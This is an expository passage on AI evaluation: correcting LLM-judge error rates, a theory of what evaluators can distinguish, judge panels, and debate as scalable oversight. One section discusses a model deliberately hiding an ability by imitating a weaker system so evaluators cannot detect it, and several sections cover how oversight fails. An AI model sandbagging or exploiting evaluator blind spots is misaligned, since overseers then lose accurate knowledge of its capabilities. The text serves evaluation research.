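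The saving is usually smaller than the limit. If the model and the judge are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the evaluator needs 74 expert labels instead of 100. If the judge is right 95% of the time, 27 are enough. Dorner and colleagues also found smaller savings in experiments than their theorem allows.

Judges seem to save less expert labelling on research proposals. If 70% of a system's proposals are sound, and a judge classifies sound and unsound proposals each correctly 60% of the time, unlimited verdicts from that judge save about 3 in every 100 expert labels.

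### If we already know the judge's error rates

The evaluator in that argument has to learn about the judge's mistakes from expert labels. If we already know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, we can correct for them without any new labels:

failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers. If it flags 26% of a new model's answers, the formula gives a failure rate of (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%. With enough verdicts, we can make this estimate as precise as we like.

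But the judge's error rates have to apply to the new model. Suppose the new model's answers are more unusual than those of earlier models, and the judge wrongly flags 20% of the good ones. It will then flag 34% of all answers, and the formula will give a failure rate of 30% when the true rate is still 20%. Something similar happened when judges read the first reasoning models' transcripts, where the correction also depended on how the judge had treated older models.

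Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore estimate the error rates and the failure rate together. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts grade a small sample of answers that the judge has also graded.
2. The results give a plausible range for the judge's detection rate and another for its false alarm rate.
3. A computer finds the failure rate and error rates that best fit all the grades, keeping the error rates within those ranges.

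The ranges stop the estimates from drifting to implausible values when there are few expert grades, although wrong ranges introduce some bias. Shen and colleagues report up to about 9% lower squared error than comparable methods. A version that lets the judge's accuracy vary with its stated confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of expert grades, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more grades. That is useful when experts are expensive, but the method still needs experts who can recognise a good answer.

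### A floor but not a ceiling

A system might also do better work than its judge can recognise. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes both evaluators and the systems they test by the inputs each can tell apart. If an evaluator can't tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them the same way.

Suppose there are four proposals. Proposals 1 and 2 include a control condition, while 3 and 4 don't. Proposals 2 and 4 have a subtler fault because they test a model on its own training data. The evaluator detects a missing control but not the use of training data, so it can't distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4.

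Mahran's basic test is an echo test. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same as the input to the evaluator. System F detects both the training data fault and the missing control. System T detects only the training data fault, so it has to give the same reply to proposals 1 and 3, and likewise to 2 and 4.

| Proposal sent | Control? | Tests on training data? | F's reply | T's reply |
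|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 (pass) | 1 (pass) |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 (pass) | 2 (pass) |
| 3 | No | No | 3 (pass) | 1 (fail) |
| 4 | No | Yes | 3 (pass) | 2 (fail) |

F passes every time by ignoring what it knows about the training data, so its replies are the same as those of a system that notices only what the evaluator notices. T can't avoid failing, because any reply that passes for proposal 1 fails for proposal 3. The test catches T even though T can spot a fault that the evaluator can't.

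Mahran proves that both results hold in general. If a system can distinguish everything its evaluator can, it can pass every test that the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has an acceptable reply. A system that confuses two inputs the evaluator can tell apart must fail the echo test on one of them once the evaluator has tried both. A pass therefore shows that the system makes at least the distinctions the evaluator makes, but it cannot rule out that the system makes others.

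Harder questions don't solve this problem if the same evaluator grades them. In the example, the evaluator can't reliably mark any question whose correct answer differs between proposals 1 and 2. The evaluator also can't notice what it is missing, because a pass looks the same whether the evaluator is good or poor.

The same reasoning applies to a system that deliberately hides an ability. If it copies a weaker system exactly, even a much sharper evaluator can't tell from its behaviour that it is hiding anything. An evaluator who treats failures on the echo test as a sign of hiding would accuse honest weak systems and clear the perfect imitators. In experiments on password-locked models, fine-tuning often recovered the hidden ability. This doesn't conflict with the argument, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and Mahran counts the result as a different system.

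### How realistic the assumptions are

The theory assumes that a system always gives the same reply to the same input and doesn't remember earlier tests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which Mahran handles by counting the random choice as part of the input. In practice, randomness lets a weaker system pass by luck. If T guesses when it sees proposal 1 or 3, it has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both. Over ten independent repeats, its chance of passing every time is less than one in a million. The theory doesn't cover systems that keep notes between tests, as many AI agents do.

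Mahran's theorem also ignores how much computation a reply takes. It shows that some pattern of replies would let F pass as the evaluator's equal, but to produce them F would need information about how the evaluator sees each input and the ability to compute the right replies. A real model might make mistakes, which would show that it wasn't an exact copy of the weaker system. They wouldn't show that it was hiding anything, because some honest system could have made the same mistakes. So perfect hiding may be rare in practice, but it is still hard to prove from behaviour alone that a model is hiding something.

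A test is sure to expose a weaker system only if it covers every input. TASTE used 92 of the 1,225 pairs that its 50 proposals could form, and those proposals are a tiny sample of possible research. A system that confuses only a few inputs could easily pass such a test, so even the minimum ability that the test establishes applies only to the inputs tested.

The most important limit is that a system can tell inputs apart without being good at a task. A program that copies whatever it receives passes the echo test perfectly without understanding any of it. A system must be able to distinguish a sound proposal from a flawed one to judge both correctly, but it may distinguish them and still prefer the flawed one. Mahran's result is therefore strongest as a warning about negative findings. An evaluator can't conclude from poor behaviour that a system lacks an ability without assuming that the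 system was trying.

### Panels of different judges

In Mahran's theory, another judge helps only if it can tell apart at least one pair of inputs that the existing judges all confuse. In the example, two evaluators could together distinguish all four proposals if the second missed absent controls but noticed the training data. A second evaluator who confused the same proposals as the first would add nothing.

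Some evidence suggests that varied panels work. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues compared a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel agreed more closely with people, showed less favouritism towards models from its own members' families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

But models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Together with Goel and colleagues' results, this suggests that panels of the best models may offer less protection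 than one would expect from the number of models on them.

A majority vote can also discard a valid objection. If only one judge in five notices that a proposal tests on training data, the other four will outvote it. An evaluator could instead investigate every objection, but that requires someone who can tell good objections from bad ones, and adding judges produces more false alarms. If each of five judges wrongly objects to 10% of sound proposals, and their mistakes are independent, at least one judge will object to about 41% of them.

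### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

Debate can help a judge see differences it would otherwise miss. The evaluator in the example can't tell proposal 1 from proposal 2. If a debater quotes the two sentences showing that the same data is used for training and testing, the evaluator may be able to see the fault. A system hiding its ability won't point out the fault, but an opponent trying to win has a reason to.

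Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that received only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters with opposing answers chose the pixels. Irving and colleagues also showed that, with perfect debaters, a fast judge could in theory settle the same large class of problems as an interactive proof.

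That guarantee depends on the honest debater finding the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater can break a claim into so many steps that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this by having one debater break the claim into smaller claims while the other only estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. A long mathematical proof may not meet this condition, because one false step can ruin it. An argument with several independent lines of evidence is more likely to meet it.

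Experiments support debate most clearly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, using quotations that a program had checked. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

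The gap in ability between debater and judge also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues gave both sides of an oversight game Elo ratings, as in chess, and estimated how the outcome depends on general ability. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, even with the best choice of intermediate overseers. Their estimates for three other games, including one about finding deliberate faults in code, were between 9% and 14%. The estimated success rates fell as the gap grew.

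Research proposals are probably a harder case than stories. A debater can settle a misreading with a quotation, but not a disagreement about how well an untested technique will generalise or whether novelty matters more than feasibility. Misreadings caused about one in six of the disagreements in TASTE. One direct test would be to have strong models debate each of TASTE's 92 pairs before a weaker judge. If the judge's verdicts with and without debate were unrelated, its agreement with the researchers would have to rise by about 14 percentage points for the improvement to be distinguishable from chance.
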